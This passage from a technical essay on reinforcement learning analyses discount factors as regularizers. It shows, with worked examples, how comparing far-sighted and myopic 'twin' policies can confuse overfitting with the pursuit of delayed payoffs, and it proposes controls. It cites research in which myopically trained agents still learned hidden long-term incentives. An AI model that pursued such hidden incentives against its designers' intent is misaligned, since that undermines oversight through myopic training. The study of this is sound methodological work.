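where N is the number of recorded steps and A is proportional to √(c/N), apart from a slowly changing logarithm. Treating A as constant, we can set the derivative with respect to h to zero, which gives

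h = 1/(2A)

The effective horizon that minimizes the bound is therefore proportional to √(N/c), until it reaches h_eval. If the best horizon under the bound is 10 with 10,000 steps, it is 20 with 40,000 steps and 100 with a million. Quadrupling the coverage coefficient halves the horizon, as does cutting the data to a quarter. The second term is the horizon term from Jiang and colleagues' bound and is usually just as loose, so these figures show only how the trade-off changes.

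This result and the gridworld experiments both suggest that lowering γ should help less with expert data, which are uneven but cover the best policy well. They conflict when uneven data also miss much of the best policy. Amit and colleagues found that regularization helped less with uneven data, whereas the bound suggests lowering γ when coverage is poor.

However, the two studies measured different things. The gridworld experiment scored the accuracy of values in all states for a fixed policy, with no penalty for uncertainty. Hu and colleagues' bound concerns the loss of a policy chosen by a learner that penalizes uncertainty. Knowing how uneven the data are is therefore not enough to predict the effect of lowering γ.

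### Other safeguards against overfitting

The benefit of a lower γ also depends on whether an offline algorithm already penalizes uncertainty. If it does, Hu and colleagues expect a lower γ to help when data are few or cover the best policy poorly. If it doesn't, they expect a lower γ to help when data are plentiful and have good coverage, because it then partly substitutes for the penalty. Their experiments on small random environments and on D4RL, a standard collection of offline data sets, support both predictions.

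They list no benefit from a lower γ for an algorithm that already penalizes uncertainty and has plentiful data with good coverage, probably because the harm from ignoring later rewards outweighs any gain. They also list none for an algorithm that lacks such a penalty and has little or poor data, presumably because a lower γ is too weak a safeguard by itself. The same reduction in γ could therefore help one offline algorithm and harm another on the same data set.

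Amit and colleagues found that regularizers can complement each other. When they varied γ and the strength of an L2 penalty together in one gridworld experiment, combining the two could considerably improve the resulting policies. If the two methods were exactly equivalent, combining them would only produce a stronger version of the same penalty. But the two penalties differ when the agent visits some states far more often than others, as it does under an improving policy.

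The differences were larger with neural networks. In the simulated robot tasks, L2 regularization sometimes helped less than lowering γ and sometimes more, especially with fewer training steps. L2 regularization acts on the network's weights, while lowering γ acts on its outputs, but Amit and colleagues don't establish what determines which works better.

The design of the comparison may also have contributed. The researchers applied the L2 penalty only to the critic and kept γ at 0.999, an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. The penalty may limit overfitting at that horizon without removing other difficulties of learning long-horizon values, such as noisier returns. Lowering γ may also reduce those difficulties, so we cannot conclude that it is the better regularizer when it outperforms an L2 penalty.

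Standard settings for these robot tasks already combine an L2 penalty of about 0.01 with a γ of 0.99. Amit and colleagues report that these settings worked well in some cases, but that stronger regularization could significantly improve performance in others. So a policy with the usual γ may still be overfitting.

### When the largest reward is far away

The benefit can reverse in River Swim, which has six states in a row, with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. Swimming left always succeeds, while swimming right is against the current and often fails. An agent that starts on the left must give up the small reward for several steps to reach the large one.

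Consider a simplified version. Each attempt to swim right moves the agent one state with probability q and otherwise leaves it where it is. The agent receives the reward at either end for every step it stays there. Crossing the river takes five successful attempts, and the delay multiplies the value of the large reward by

[ qγ / (1 − (1 − q)γ) ]⁵

on average. Crossing is worthwhile if the ratio of the large reward to the small one is greater than 1 divided by this number.

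| Discount factor γ | Ratio needed when q = 0.4 | Ratio needed when q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 525 | 1,530 |

Suppose the large reward is four times the small one and q is 0.4. Planners with perfect models would cross at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9. If they instead estimate q as 0.3 from limited data, the planner at 0.99 still crosses, but the one at 0.9 stays on the left. The lower γ makes the decision more sensitive to an error in the model, which is the opposite of what a regularizer should do.

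Rathnam and colleagues point out that the harm from an estimation error in River Swim depends on its direction. Underestimating the chance of moving right can make the agent choose the wrong action, while even a larger overestimate only strengthens its preference for the correct one.

One prior designed for this task assumes that one action always moves the agent left and the other always moves it right. It had a lower loss than the methods that assume the same next-state distribution for both actions. This prior adds information to scarce data but preserves the connection between swimming right and reaching the large reward, so it can regularize the model strongly without making the planner myopic.

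The researchers repeated the comparison in a continuous version of River Swim, where the agent's position is a number between 0 and 1. A separate regularization strength for each state and action gave a lower loss than any single value of γ, including the evaluation discount factor. But planning far ahead matters less in this environment than one might expect from its name, because the agent jumps to a random position 50 per cent of the time when it tries to go right and 25 per cent when it goes left.

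Every transition therefore includes at least a 25 per cent chance of the same random jump. By the equivalence between discounting and mixing transitions, planning with a discount factor of 0.99 gives the same policy as removing that shared jump and planning with a factor of about 0.74. The effective horizon is about 4 steps, so the result is weak evidence about strategies whose rewards come much later. The random jumps also match the uniform distribution that the regularizer assumes, which may have helped the researchers' method.

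Their method did not work well for fitted Q-iteration, which learns action values without a model. Even using a single regularization strength for all state-action pairs worked better. The method sets the strength for each pair to minimize the error in that pair's value, but a good policy depends on the differences between values. If all the estimates are too high, for example, the method replaces the future value of every above-average action with the overall average, which removes useful distinctions between the most promising actions.

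In River Swim, the researchers also varied the amount of data from 2 to 17 runs of 20 steps. With more data, the model-free methods approached the performance of the model-based ones, but by the time they had enough data to perform well, they no longer needed regularization.

### Slow mixing and hidden information

To isolate the effect of mixing time, Amit and colleagues changed the eigenvalues of the transition matrix. They found that a lower γ helped more when mixing was slow. The same was true of an L2 penalty, so the pattern probably does not reflect a special advantage of short horizons.

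Reducing noise removed more error than ignoring longer-lasting consequences added, but the researchers measured only how accurate the values were for a fixed policy. An agent using the γ that gives the most accurate values overall could still miss a strategy whose payoff arrives slowly.

A learner can make similar errors when it observes only part of the state. If the warehouse robot cannot see whether a distant aisle is blocked, its estimates average over both cases, and planning several steps ahead can compound the resulting errors. Chen, Kochenderfer and Spaan (2018) found that lower discount factors had a regularizing effect in such settings, and François-Lavet and colleagues (2019) studied similar effects.

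### Longer plans in learned world models

Recent work on world models also finds that planning further ahead can reduce performance. A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The agent in *HaM-World* (2026) uses one to predict the results of many action sequences, takes the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens and plans again.

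The agent normally plans 6 steps ahead. Extending the plan beyond a point between 6 and 14 steps reduced the reward in three of four simulated control tasks, even though planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The model's prediction errors grow quickly the further ahead it predicts, which may explain the lower reward.

| Task | Error 3 steps ahead | Error 5 steps ahead | Error 7 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
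| Finger Spin | 0.72 | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| Reacher Easy | 1.28 | 2.36 | 3.68 |
| Cheetah Run | 1.21 | 1.88 | 2.74 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.77 | 1.30 | 1.97 |

The squared errors in the *HaM-World* model's internal representation of the environment grow by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5 between 3 and 7 steps. The errors of TD-MPC2, an earlier world-model agent, start higher but grow by less than 5 per cent over the same range. At 20 steps, *HaM-World* no longer has the lowest error in any of the four tasks. The best planning horizon may therefore depend more on this model than on the tasks.

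The training procedure may also favour short plans. The model was trained on sequences of only 8 steps, so longer plans rely on predictions further ahead than it was trained to make. A longer horizon also gives the planner more actions to choose, which makes it less likely to find a good sequence unless it considers more candidates. With only three training runs per task, small differences in reward between horizons could be due to chance.

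Lengthening these plans differs from raising the discount factor. For a plan of H steps, the agent chooses actions to maximize

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹R_H + γᴴV

where the world model predicts the rewards and V is the estimated value of the state at the end of the plan. This value includes all later rewards, so an agent with a 6-step plan can still pursue a reward 50 steps away. A myopic twin with an optimization horizon of 6 steps would have no final value term and would ignore that reward.

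Increasing H replaces part of the value function's estimate with the world model's predictions, which helps only if those predictions are more accurate at that distance. The drop in reward beyond 6 to 14 steps is therefore evidence about errors in long predictions. It does not show that an agent would do better by giving less weight to late rewards.

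## How can these effects be mistaken for selection of delayed-payoff strategies?

A change in γ can make a useless behaviour look like a delayed-payoff strategy, or hide a real one. The following constructed example uses calculated numbers, not experimental results.

An agent chooses once between two actions. Action A gives an immediate reward of 1.0, and action B gives 0.9. Either action has a 0.5 probability of leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 on the next step, after which the task ends. A is better at every discount factor because B gives 0.1 less reward now and no more expected reward later.

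The agent plans by certainty equivalence, as in the analysis by Jiang and colleagues. It knows the rewards but has to estimate the two probabilities from 4 trials of each action. If the estimates are p_A and p_B, it values A at 1.0 + γp_A and B at 0.9 + γp_B, so it picks B when

p_B − p_A > 0.1/γ

At γ = 0.99, the planner picks B only if the gap between the estimates exceeds 0.101. With 4 trials per action, the gap can only be a multiple of 0.25, so one extra success for B is enough. At γ = 0.3, the gap must exceed 0.333, which takes two extra successes. At γ = 0, the planner ignores the next step and never picks B.

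The successes with B plus the failures with A follow the same distribution as the number of heads in 8 tosses of a fair coin. One extra success for B corresponds to at least 5 heads, and two to at least 6:

P(B at γ = 0.99) = (56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 93/256 ≈ 36.3%

P(B at γ = 0.3) = (28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 37/256 ≈ 14.5%

With 400 trials per action, B needs at least 41 extra successes at γ = 0.99. The difference in successes has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 14.1, so B reaches that margin in about 0.2 per cent of data sets.

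Now suppose that B reaches the paying state with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. It still costs 0.1, but it brings an expected 0.3 more on the next step, so it is a real delayed-payoff strategy and is worthwhile at any γ above 1/3. At γ = 0.99, B is worth 1.692 and A is worth 1.495. With 4 trials per action, the chance that B has more successes than A is

0.0256 × 0.0625 + 0.1536 × 0.3125 + 0.4096 × 0.6875 + 0.4096 × 0.9375 ≈ 71.5%

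The first number in each product is the chance that B succeeds 1, 2, 3 or 4 times, and the second is the chance that A succeeds fewer times than that.

| γ | Trials per action | Picks B when it has no delayed advantage | Picks B when it has a delayed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | never | never |
| 0.3 | 4 | 14.5% | 41.9% |
| 0.3 | 400 | almost never | about 15% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 36.3% | 71.5% |
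| 0.99 | 400 | about 0.2% | almost always |

### False positives

Suppose an experimenter sees the planner with γ = 0.99 pick B, then trains an otherwise identical planner with γ = 0 on the same 8 trials. The second planner picks A, and the experimenter concludes that the first picked B because B leads to more reward later. This conclusion is wrong if B has no delayed advantage. In that case, the first planner picked B because it overfitted the 8 trials, and the second could not make the same mistake because it ignores the next step.

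The pair produces this misleading result in 36.3 per cent of data sets when there is no delayed payoff, and the same result in 71.5 per cent when there is one. The result is therefore only about twice as likely with a real payoff, so an experimenter who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now put the probability of a real payoff at only about 66 per cent. With 400 trials per action, the result would be nearly 500 times as likely with a real payoff as without one.

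A twin with γ = 0.3 gives even weaker evidence. It differs from the far-sighted planner only when B has exactly one extra success, which happens in 21.9 per cent of data sets without a delayed advantage and 29.6 per cent of those with a delayed advantage. A twin with γ = 0.9 would give no evidence, because with 4 trials per action every planner with γ above 0.4 needs just one extra success to choose B, so they all make the same choices.

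The problem is worse because experimenters usually test a behaviour they have already seen in the far-sighted policy. If B has no delayed advantage, a second planner trained at 0.99 on fresh trials will pick A 63.7 per cent of the time, so B can disappear without any change in γ. If the far-sighted planner faces 20 separate choices of this kind, it will pick the worse action in about 7 of them on average, while a twin with γ = 0 will never do so. Someone who searches all 20 for a behaviour the twin lacks is almost certain to find one.

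A large data set does not prevent the error if it includes few trials of the odd behaviour. With 400 trials of A and 4 of B, the far-sighted planner still wrongly picks B in about 31 per cent of data sets. Its estimate for A is now accurate, but 3 successes out of 4 are enough to make B look better.

### False negatives

When B's delayed advantage is real, the far-sighted planner fails to find it in 28.5 per cent of small data sets. Neither twin then picks B, and the experimenter may conclude that there is no reason to pick it. Another 396 trials of each action would almost certainly reverse that conclusion.

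The myopic twin, with γ = 0.3 and the same data as the far-sighted planner, picks B in 41.9 per cent of small data sets. This is a mistake by the twin's own objective, because A is better by 0.01 at γ = 0.3. When both policies pick B, the experimenter may rule out a delayed payoff. The pattern the test is meant to detect, where only the far-sighted policy picks B, appears in 29.6 per cent of data sets.

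The myopic twin sometimes learns a short-delay strategy more reliably than the far-sighted policy because the twin's returns are less noisy. This happened with the warehouse robot, whose extra deliveries came after only 2 steps. If the behaviour appears only in the twin, an experimenter could easily conclude that it doesn't depend on later reward.

In these cases the discount factor controls how much later reward influences the twin, but other parts of training can bring that influence back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests for this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own past self. Defecting pays more now, while cooperating pays off later. An agent trained with γ = 0 should learn to defect, but Q-learning agents sometimes learned to cooperate.

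Failures could also become common when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that benefits from its own earlier cooperation is more likely to survive, even if its own updates ignore later reward. A myopic twin trained this way could therefore keep a delayed-payoff strategy because of that payoff, even with a discount factor of 0.

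### Competence mistaken for motive

Krueger and colleagues also define three terms for what a comparison of twins can and can't show. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. They point out that a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or bad luck.

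Experimenters train a myopic twin to find out which incentives a lower γ hides, but they see only which behaviours each policy ended up with. When B's advantage is real, the incentive to pick it is revealed at γ = 0.99, yet with 4 trials per action the planner picks B only 71.5 per cent of the time. When B has no advantage, there is no incentive to pick it, but the planner still does so in 36.3 per cent of data sets.

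A difference in competence can thus look like a difference in what two policies aim for. When there is no delayed advantage, the far-sighted planner makes more mistakes, which lower its performance on the long-term measure by an average of 0.036 per decision. These mistakes make it seem willing to give up reward now for reward later.

The myopic twin may instead be the less competent of the two. Like some of the low-γ learners that van Seijen and colleagues tested, it may fail even by its own objective. It could then lack a complicated strategy only because it had learned very little. Amit and colleagues found that the benefit of a lower γ depends on the data, so the same two discount factors could favour the myopic policy on one data set and the far-sighted policy on another.

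### The identification problem

Even a competent planner's choices may fit more than one explanation. In the example, the planner's choice depends on γ and the estimated probabilities only through the product γ(p_B − p_A), so halving γ has the same effect as halving the estimated difference p_B − p_A. We can therefore describe a twin that avoids B either as caring less about later reward or as believing that its actions affect later reward less.

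Rathnam and colleagues prove this in general with their transition-mixing theorem. Here, a planner with γ = 0.3 makes the same choices as one with γ = 0.99 that assumes a 69.7 per cent chance that the next state will be drawn from the same distribution whichever action it takes. If B has one extra success, the second planner shrinks the gap between the estimates from 0.25 to about 0.076. Discounting by 0.99 gives 0.075, the same as 0.3 × 0.25. This is less than the 0.1 lost by choosing B, so both planners pick A.

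Even an experimenter who set γ can't tell from the choices why lowering it removed the behaviour, because both descriptions predict the same choice on every possible data set of this size. For the same reason, a low discount factor is weak evidence of its designers' priorities. Rathnam and colleagues note that planners in mobile health, medicine and education often use a reduced γ, or even 0, particularly when data are scarce. The designers of a treatment planner may care a great deal about a patient's long-term health and still choose a low γ because they have little data.

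Two planners that make the same choices with little data can choose differently with more. Suppose a patient but sceptical planner keeps γ at 0.99 and adds 9.2 imaginary observations per action, split evenly between success and failure. With 4 real trials per action, it makes the same choices as the planner with γ = 0.3. With 400, its imaginary observations have little effect, and it almost always picks B if the delayed advantage is real. The planner with γ = 0.3 picks B in only about 15 per cent of data sets with 400 trials per action, and in fewer than 0.1 per cent of those with 4,000.

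Economists face a related problem when they try to infer people's discount factors from their choices. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) starts from the known result that, without further restrictions, choices fit any discount factor, because some set of payoffs would explain them under each one. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) proves something similar for an agent that decides when to stop. If the chance of stopping never falls from one period to the next, the pattern fits any degree of impatience unless the researcher restricts the possible payoffs.

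A common response is to look for situations that change future payoffs but not present ones. Under one US drug insurance scheme, patients paid 25 per cent of their costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A far-sighted patient nearing $2,510 late in the year would cut back before reaching it, while a myopic patient would cut back only afterwards.

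Abbring and Daljord show that even this sort of evidence does not always identify a single discount factor. In one of their examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices equally well. A person may respond weakly to a change in the future because they care little about the future, or because they care a lot about it but have little at stake.

Economists usually assume that they know what people expect. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), for example, assumes that agents' expectations match the transitions in the data. Someone comparing twins knows the rewards and the discount factors but cannot safely make the same assumption, because a planner with 4 trials per action can have expectations that are far from the truth.

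Inaccurate expectations can by themselves look like impatience, as Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show. Their agent gives future rewards full weight but can only estimate their size, and its estimates get noisier with distance. It therefore pulls each estimate towards μ, the average for rewards of that kind. A reward of true size u that lies t steps ahead gets an average estimate of

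μ + D(t)(u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + noise variance at t / variance of rewards)

If μ is 0, the estimate is D(t)u, as if the agent were discounting.

One of their examples is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving would cost 2, and hitting the pothole would cost 4. Potholes cost 1 on average, with a variance of 1, and the noise in the driver's estimate has a variance of 9. The average estimate of this pothole's cost is then 1 + 3/10 = 1.3, so the typical driver, who cares about the damage but underestimates it, does not swerve.

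Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who knows the true rewards and assumes that the agent is discounting them. They prove that this scientist will recover D(t), up to a constant factor, and mistake it for a time preference. The analogy with a low γ is imperfect because D(t) falls by a constant factor per step, as ordinary discounting does, only if the noise variance grows exponentially with distance. Gabaix and Laibson consider that assumption heroic.

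Their account also predicts that people and animals will seem more patient when they understand a choice better. They cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden (2015) in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a foraging task with similar timing. A fixed preference for early reward would not explain the difference. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020) extends the idea by letting people put more mental effort into some choices than others, which can explain why they tend to be more patient about larger rewards.

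### Are timing and regularization really separate?

One could object that a lower γ regularizes planning because it gives less weight to later payoffs. In the example, B can gain at most 1 over A on the next step, if B always reaches the rewarded state and A never does. If γ is below 0.1, even that gain is worth less than B's immediate penalty of 0.1, so B is never optimal. We can describe this same inequality by saying that fewer policies can be optimal or that the later payoff no longer offsets the immediate penalty.

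The objection also applies to the false positive. The far-sighted planner picks B because one lucky trial led it to predict a larger reward on the next step. An experimenter is therefore right to say that the planner picked B for a predicted later payoff, but would be wrong to say that B actually brings more reward later.

If we know the true probabilities, we can separate the effect of scarce data from the effect lowering γ would have on a perfectly informed planner. When B has no delayed advantage, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0 would not change an informed planner's choice, so the entire 36.3-point fall in the rate of picking B comes from estimation error. When the advantage is real, an informed planner would go from always picking B to never picking it. The actual fall is only 71.5 points, because estimation error already stops the far-sighted planner from picking B in 28.5 per cent of cases.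 But an experimenter who knew the true probabilities would not need the twin.

Some effects of γ do not involve delayed payoffs. A fixed entropy bonus can make the myopic policy less reliable than its far-sighted counterpart even when the better choice gives more reward from the first step, so the overlap between timing and regularization does not explain that difference.

The comparison is still a valid test of what lowering γ does to a given algorithm with a given amount of data. If the only goal is to prevent B, setting γ to 0 works whether or not B has a delayed advantage. But whether this is a good idea depends on why the far-sighted planner picked B. With 4 trials per action, setting γ to 0 raises the long-term objective by an average of 0.036 per decision if B has no delayed advantage, and lowers it by an average of 0.141 if B has one.

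## Which controls separate payoff timing from regularization?

Lowering γ changes both how much a delayed payoff counts and how well a policy learns, so a useful control has to change only one of these. Most of the techniques are already in the literature, but researchers developed them to improve performance or prove equivalences. Using them to explain a policy's behavior usually means extending the published results.

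### Changing the payoff instead of the discount factor

The most direct control removes the delayed payoff and trains again at both discount factors, with the same algorithm and amount of data. This crossed design follows from the two-action example, in which action B gives up 0.1 now. Removing the payoff there means lowering B's chance of reaching the rewarded state from 0.8 to 0.5, the same as A's. With 4 trials per action, the planner picks B at these rates:

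| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has a delayed advantage | 71.5% | 0% | 71.5 points |
| B has no delayed advantage | 36.3% | 0% | 36.3 points |

Half of the 71.5-point gap in the top row remains in the bottom row, where there is no payoff to pursue, and only the other 35.2 points depend on the payoff. An experimenter who ran only the top row would attribute the whole gap to the payoff. The bottom-row gap would be zero if payoff timing were the whole explanation, and the two gaps would be equal if regularization were.

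The control must make the later reward independent of the action but keep the reward itself. If we deleted the reward on the next step, the planner with γ = 0.99 would always pick A, because nothing would follow either action. The bottom row would show no gap, and we would wrongly attribute the whole effect to payoff timing, even though deleting the reward also removes the noise that the planner overfits. The exact chance of the later reward matters much less. Giving both actions a chance of 0.65 or 0.8, instead of 0.5, changes the 36.3 per cent to 35.6 or 32.0.

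The effect of γ can also depend on the reward's scale or average level, which have nothing to do with delay, so the version without the payoff should keep both the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tested three reward functions with each of five discount factors for an agent that adjusts a search algorithm while it runs. With a scaled reward, discount factors of 0.9998 and 1 were the most robust choices by expected running time on three of four problem sizes. By another performance measure, a shifted reward with γ = 0.99 worked best.

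A different check is to move the payoff so that the reward that may follow each action arrives on the same step as the action. The planner with γ = 0 then picks B in 71.5 per cent of data sets, just like the far-sighted one. If a twin still lacked the behaviour in this version, it would have a problem with learning, and its lack of the behaviour in the original task would be weak evidence about timing. Starting training from a policy that already shows the behaviour is another way to check for a learning problem.

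The crossed design works best with a twin that is clearly too myopic to respond to the payoff. At γ = 0.3, the twin still responds, picking B in 41.9 per cent of data sets with the payoff advantage and 14.5 per cent without it. This reduces the part of the gap that depends on the payoff from 35.2 points to 7.8. The design fails when the payoff is unknown or cannot be removed without turning the task into a different one.

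### Adding data

More data should make an overfitted behaviour rarer and a behaviour with a real payoff more common, or at least no less so. The discount factors, rewards and algorithm all stay fixed. Jiang and colleagues, Arumugam and colleagues and Amit and colleagues all varied the amount of data to study losses and errors. The extra step is to track one particular behaviour. In the example, the planner with γ = 0.99 picks B at these rates:

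| Trials per action | No delayed advantage | Delayed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.3% | 71.5% |
| 20 | about 21% | about 89% |
| 100 | about 7% | 99.9% |
| 400 | 0.2% | almost always |

The two explanations predict opposite trends, so even a modest increase in data helps distinguish them. But overfitting fades slowly when the behaviour gives up little reward, and halving that loss quadruples the data needed. Bringing the error rate down to 5 per cent takes about 130 trials per action when B gives up 0.1, and about 530 when it gives up 0.05.

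The new data must include trials of the suspect behaviour, and repeated updates on the old data do not count. More data will not fix a value function that is too simple for the task, as in Petrik and Scherrer's Tetris experiments, and a fixed entropy bonus will still affect the twin more. If an agent collects its own data, longer training also gives it more chances to discover a real strategy, so a behaviour that first appears late may have either explanation.

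Even giving the myopic and far-sighted agents equal amounts of data can be difficult. *Learning to Explore* (2026) trained language-model agents with discount factors from 0.5 to 1 and found that the average number of steps per episode rose with the discount factor in every environment. If both agents train on the same number of episodes, the far-sighted one therefore sees more steps.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by equalizing the total number of tokens. They rewarded a language model for a correct final answer and discounted that reward for every token of reasoning before it. Discounting shortened the reasoning, so they gave the discounted models more attempts to keep the token totals similar. But each attempt is graded once, so the discounted models then had more graded answers to learn from.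 It would be safer to train the twin both ways, with equal tokens and with equal episodes, and check that the behaviour is the same.

### Regularizing the far-sighted policy in another way

Another control keeps γ high and limits overfitting in some other way. If the far-sighted policy still shows the behaviour when it overfits no more than its myopic twin, overfitting is an unlikely explanation. If the behaviour disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the regularizer may have removed an error or weakened the effect of a real payoff.

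Some regularizers cannot serve as controls because they reproduce the myopic policy. Amit and colleagues derived a regularizer for TD learning that is exactly equivalent to lowering γ. Training the far-sighted policy with it would remove the behaviour whether payoff timing or regularization explained the difference between the policies. In planning, mixing every transition with one common distribution has the same problem.

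Rathnam and colleagues showed that a uniform prior of fixed size also has the same effect as a lower γ when every state-action pair has the same number of real observations. The prior becomes a separate control when those counts are uneven, or when the experimenter adds data, which reduces the prior's weight.

Their state-action-specific method goes further. For a pair with n observations, it gives the uniform prior the weight

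ε* = K/(K + n), where K = Σ T(1 − T) / Σ (1/N − T)²

Both sums run over the N possible next states, and T is the probability of reaching each one. The numerator measures how random the transition is, and the denominator measures how far it is from uniform. A deterministic transition gets no regularization, while a uniform one gets a weight of 1 because the prior is then exactly right. Because the weight varies from pair to pair, the method does not reduce to a lower γ, or even to a separate discount factor for each pair.

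In practice, the method has to use an estimate of T. In the two-action example with 4 trials per action, it then picks B in exactly the same data sets as an unregularized planner. It lowers an estimate of 3 successes out of 4 from 0.75 to 0.64, but leaves 4 out of 4 at 1 because that transition looks deterministic. Any extra success for B still outweighs the 0.1 that B gives up. The method would work very well if given the true probabilities, never picking B when B had no advantage and picking it in 81.9 per cent of data sets when it did, but a planner with those probabilities would not need to regularize.

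The method did much better in the larger simulations described earlier, even with estimated probabilities. But the small example shows a limit on the whole approach, because a regularizer that only shrinks the difference between the two estimates can change only how many extra successes B needs.

| Extra successes B needs | Picked with no delayed advantage | Picked with a delayed advantage |
|---|---|---|
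| 1 | 36.3% | 71.5% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 41.9% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 15.4% |

A stricter requirement removes correct choices along with mistakes. To make fewer mistakes without losing correct choices, the planner needs more data or outside knowledge.

Arumugam and colleagues tested two alternatives to a lower γ. In one, the planner assumes that it will take a random action with probability ε at every step, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to errors in the model. They proved that the best such policy falls short of the best policy overall by at most

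Rmax ε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))]

This differs from the horizon term for planning with a discount factor of γ(1 − ε) only by a factor of γ. In the experiments, the losses from varying ε and from varying γ were nearly mirror images. The researchers suspected that planning for random actions also shortens the effective horizon, because a chain of random actions makes distant states less predictable.

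This matters more for some strategies than others. Suppose a payoff requires the right one of two actions at each of 10 steps. With ε = 0.2, the agent takes the right action 90 per cent of the time, so it completes the sequence with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. A discount factor of 0.9 would give a payoff 10 steps away the same weight. A payoff that depends mostly on a single decision loses much less, so this control suits one-off choices better than long sequences.

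Their other alternative is a smaller policy network, which leaves the weight of every reward unchanged. But a small network may be unable to represent a complicated strategy, so losing the behaviour again proves little. An L2 penalty on the critic, which Amit and colleagues tested with γ held at 0.999, is also easy to apply to neural networks. In a tabular setting with evenly visited states, though, its effect is too similar to that of lowering γ for it to be a useful control.

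To be a fair control, a regularizer that replaces a lower γ should regularize about as strongly. In 2021, Rathnam and colleagues put a lower γ, a prior and planning for random actions on one scale. Each method mixes something into the estimated transitions, and the scale measures the weight ε on what is mixed in. The methods still performed differently at the same ε. With randomly collected data, a lower γ did best in a task with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other, while planning for random actions did best in a task with a cliff. The ranking in the cliff task changed when some of the data came from the optimal policy.

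Matching the amount of overfitting directly is therefore better. The experimenter can score each policy in both the estimated model and the true environment, using the same evaluation discount factor, and then strengthen the substitute until the gap between the two scores is the same for both twins. Trying several strengths around that point would show whether the conclusion depends on an exact match.

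### Sweeping the discount factor

A pair of twins shows that a behaviour changes somewhere between two discount factors, and training at many values in between shows where. If the payoff's timing causes the change, it should come near the threshold implied by the payoff's size and delay, which is 0.933 for the robot's recharging stop. If the behaviour is an accident of the data, there is no reason to expect the change at that point. The sweep varies only γ, so it adds no new control over regularization. It helps only because the payoff explanation predicts more precisely where the change should occur.

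That prediction is hard to test with little data. In the two-action example, B's real advantage makes it worthwhile above γ = 1/3.

| γ | No advantage, 4 trials | Advantage, 4 trials | Advantage, 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.5% | 15.4% | almost never |
| 0.3 | 14.5% | 41.9% | about 15% |
| 0.35 | 14.5% | 41.9% | about 67% |
| 0.5 | 36.3% | 71.5% | almost always |
| 0.99 | 36.3% | 71.5% | almost always |

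With 4 trials, the rates jump at 0.1, 0.133, 0.2 and 0.4, whether or not the advantage is real. Those points depend only on how many extra successes B needs, and the rates do not jump at 1/3. With 400 trials, the change is centred on the correct threshold.

The threshold should also rise with the payoff's delay, from 0.933 to 0.966 if the two extra deliveries came 20 steps after recharging instead of 10. A rise alone would not show that the payoff is real, because an imagined payoff would also lose weight with delay. But imagined payoffs vary in size between data sets, so their thresholds should scatter across runs, while the threshold for a real payoff should settle at the predicted value as the data grow.

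A policy that changes gradually with γ may still be responding to payoff timing. Ayoub and colleagues compare a policy that always reaches the goal, in three or four steps, with one that takes only two steps but succeeds with probability p. If the slower policy takes three steps half the time and p is 0.8, it is better only when γ is above 0.86. Other tasks have other thresholds, so a policy trained on a mixture of tasks can change gradually even if it learns each one perfectly. One choice can also have two thresholds, as in the fork examined by Samiei and colleagues. A sweep over γ can find both, while a single pair of twins might miss them.

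*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that values both reward and information with one that plans only for reward, at discount factors of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. In two of three environments, the agents behaved identically at 0.9 and 0.95, but at 0.99 the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 points higher in one and 22 points higher in the other. Running both agents at every γ separates the advantage of seeking information from the general effect of γ. However, the agents' results could start to differ anywhere between effective horizons of 20 and 100 steps, which is too wide a range to test a prediction based on a particular delay.

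### Planning without estimation error

In a small environment with known rewards and transition probabilities, an experimenter can compute the optimal policy exactly at each discount factor, with no data to overfit, no noise and no training failure. In the two-action example, exact planning switches from A to B at γ = 1/3 if B has a real delayed advantage, and picks A at every γ if it doesn't. If the exact policies are the same at two discount factors but the trained policies differ, the difference must come from learning.

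This control directly uses the known distinction between a true model and an estimated one, and it gives the clearest answer about whether the payoff is worth pursuing. It does not show that the trained policy learned the behaviour because of that payoff. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, it establishes that an incentive is present, but a learner may show the right behaviour for some other reason. An accurate simulator is not enough for this control, because a planner limited in how many simulations it can run, like the one Jiang and colleagues tested, still makes estimation errors.

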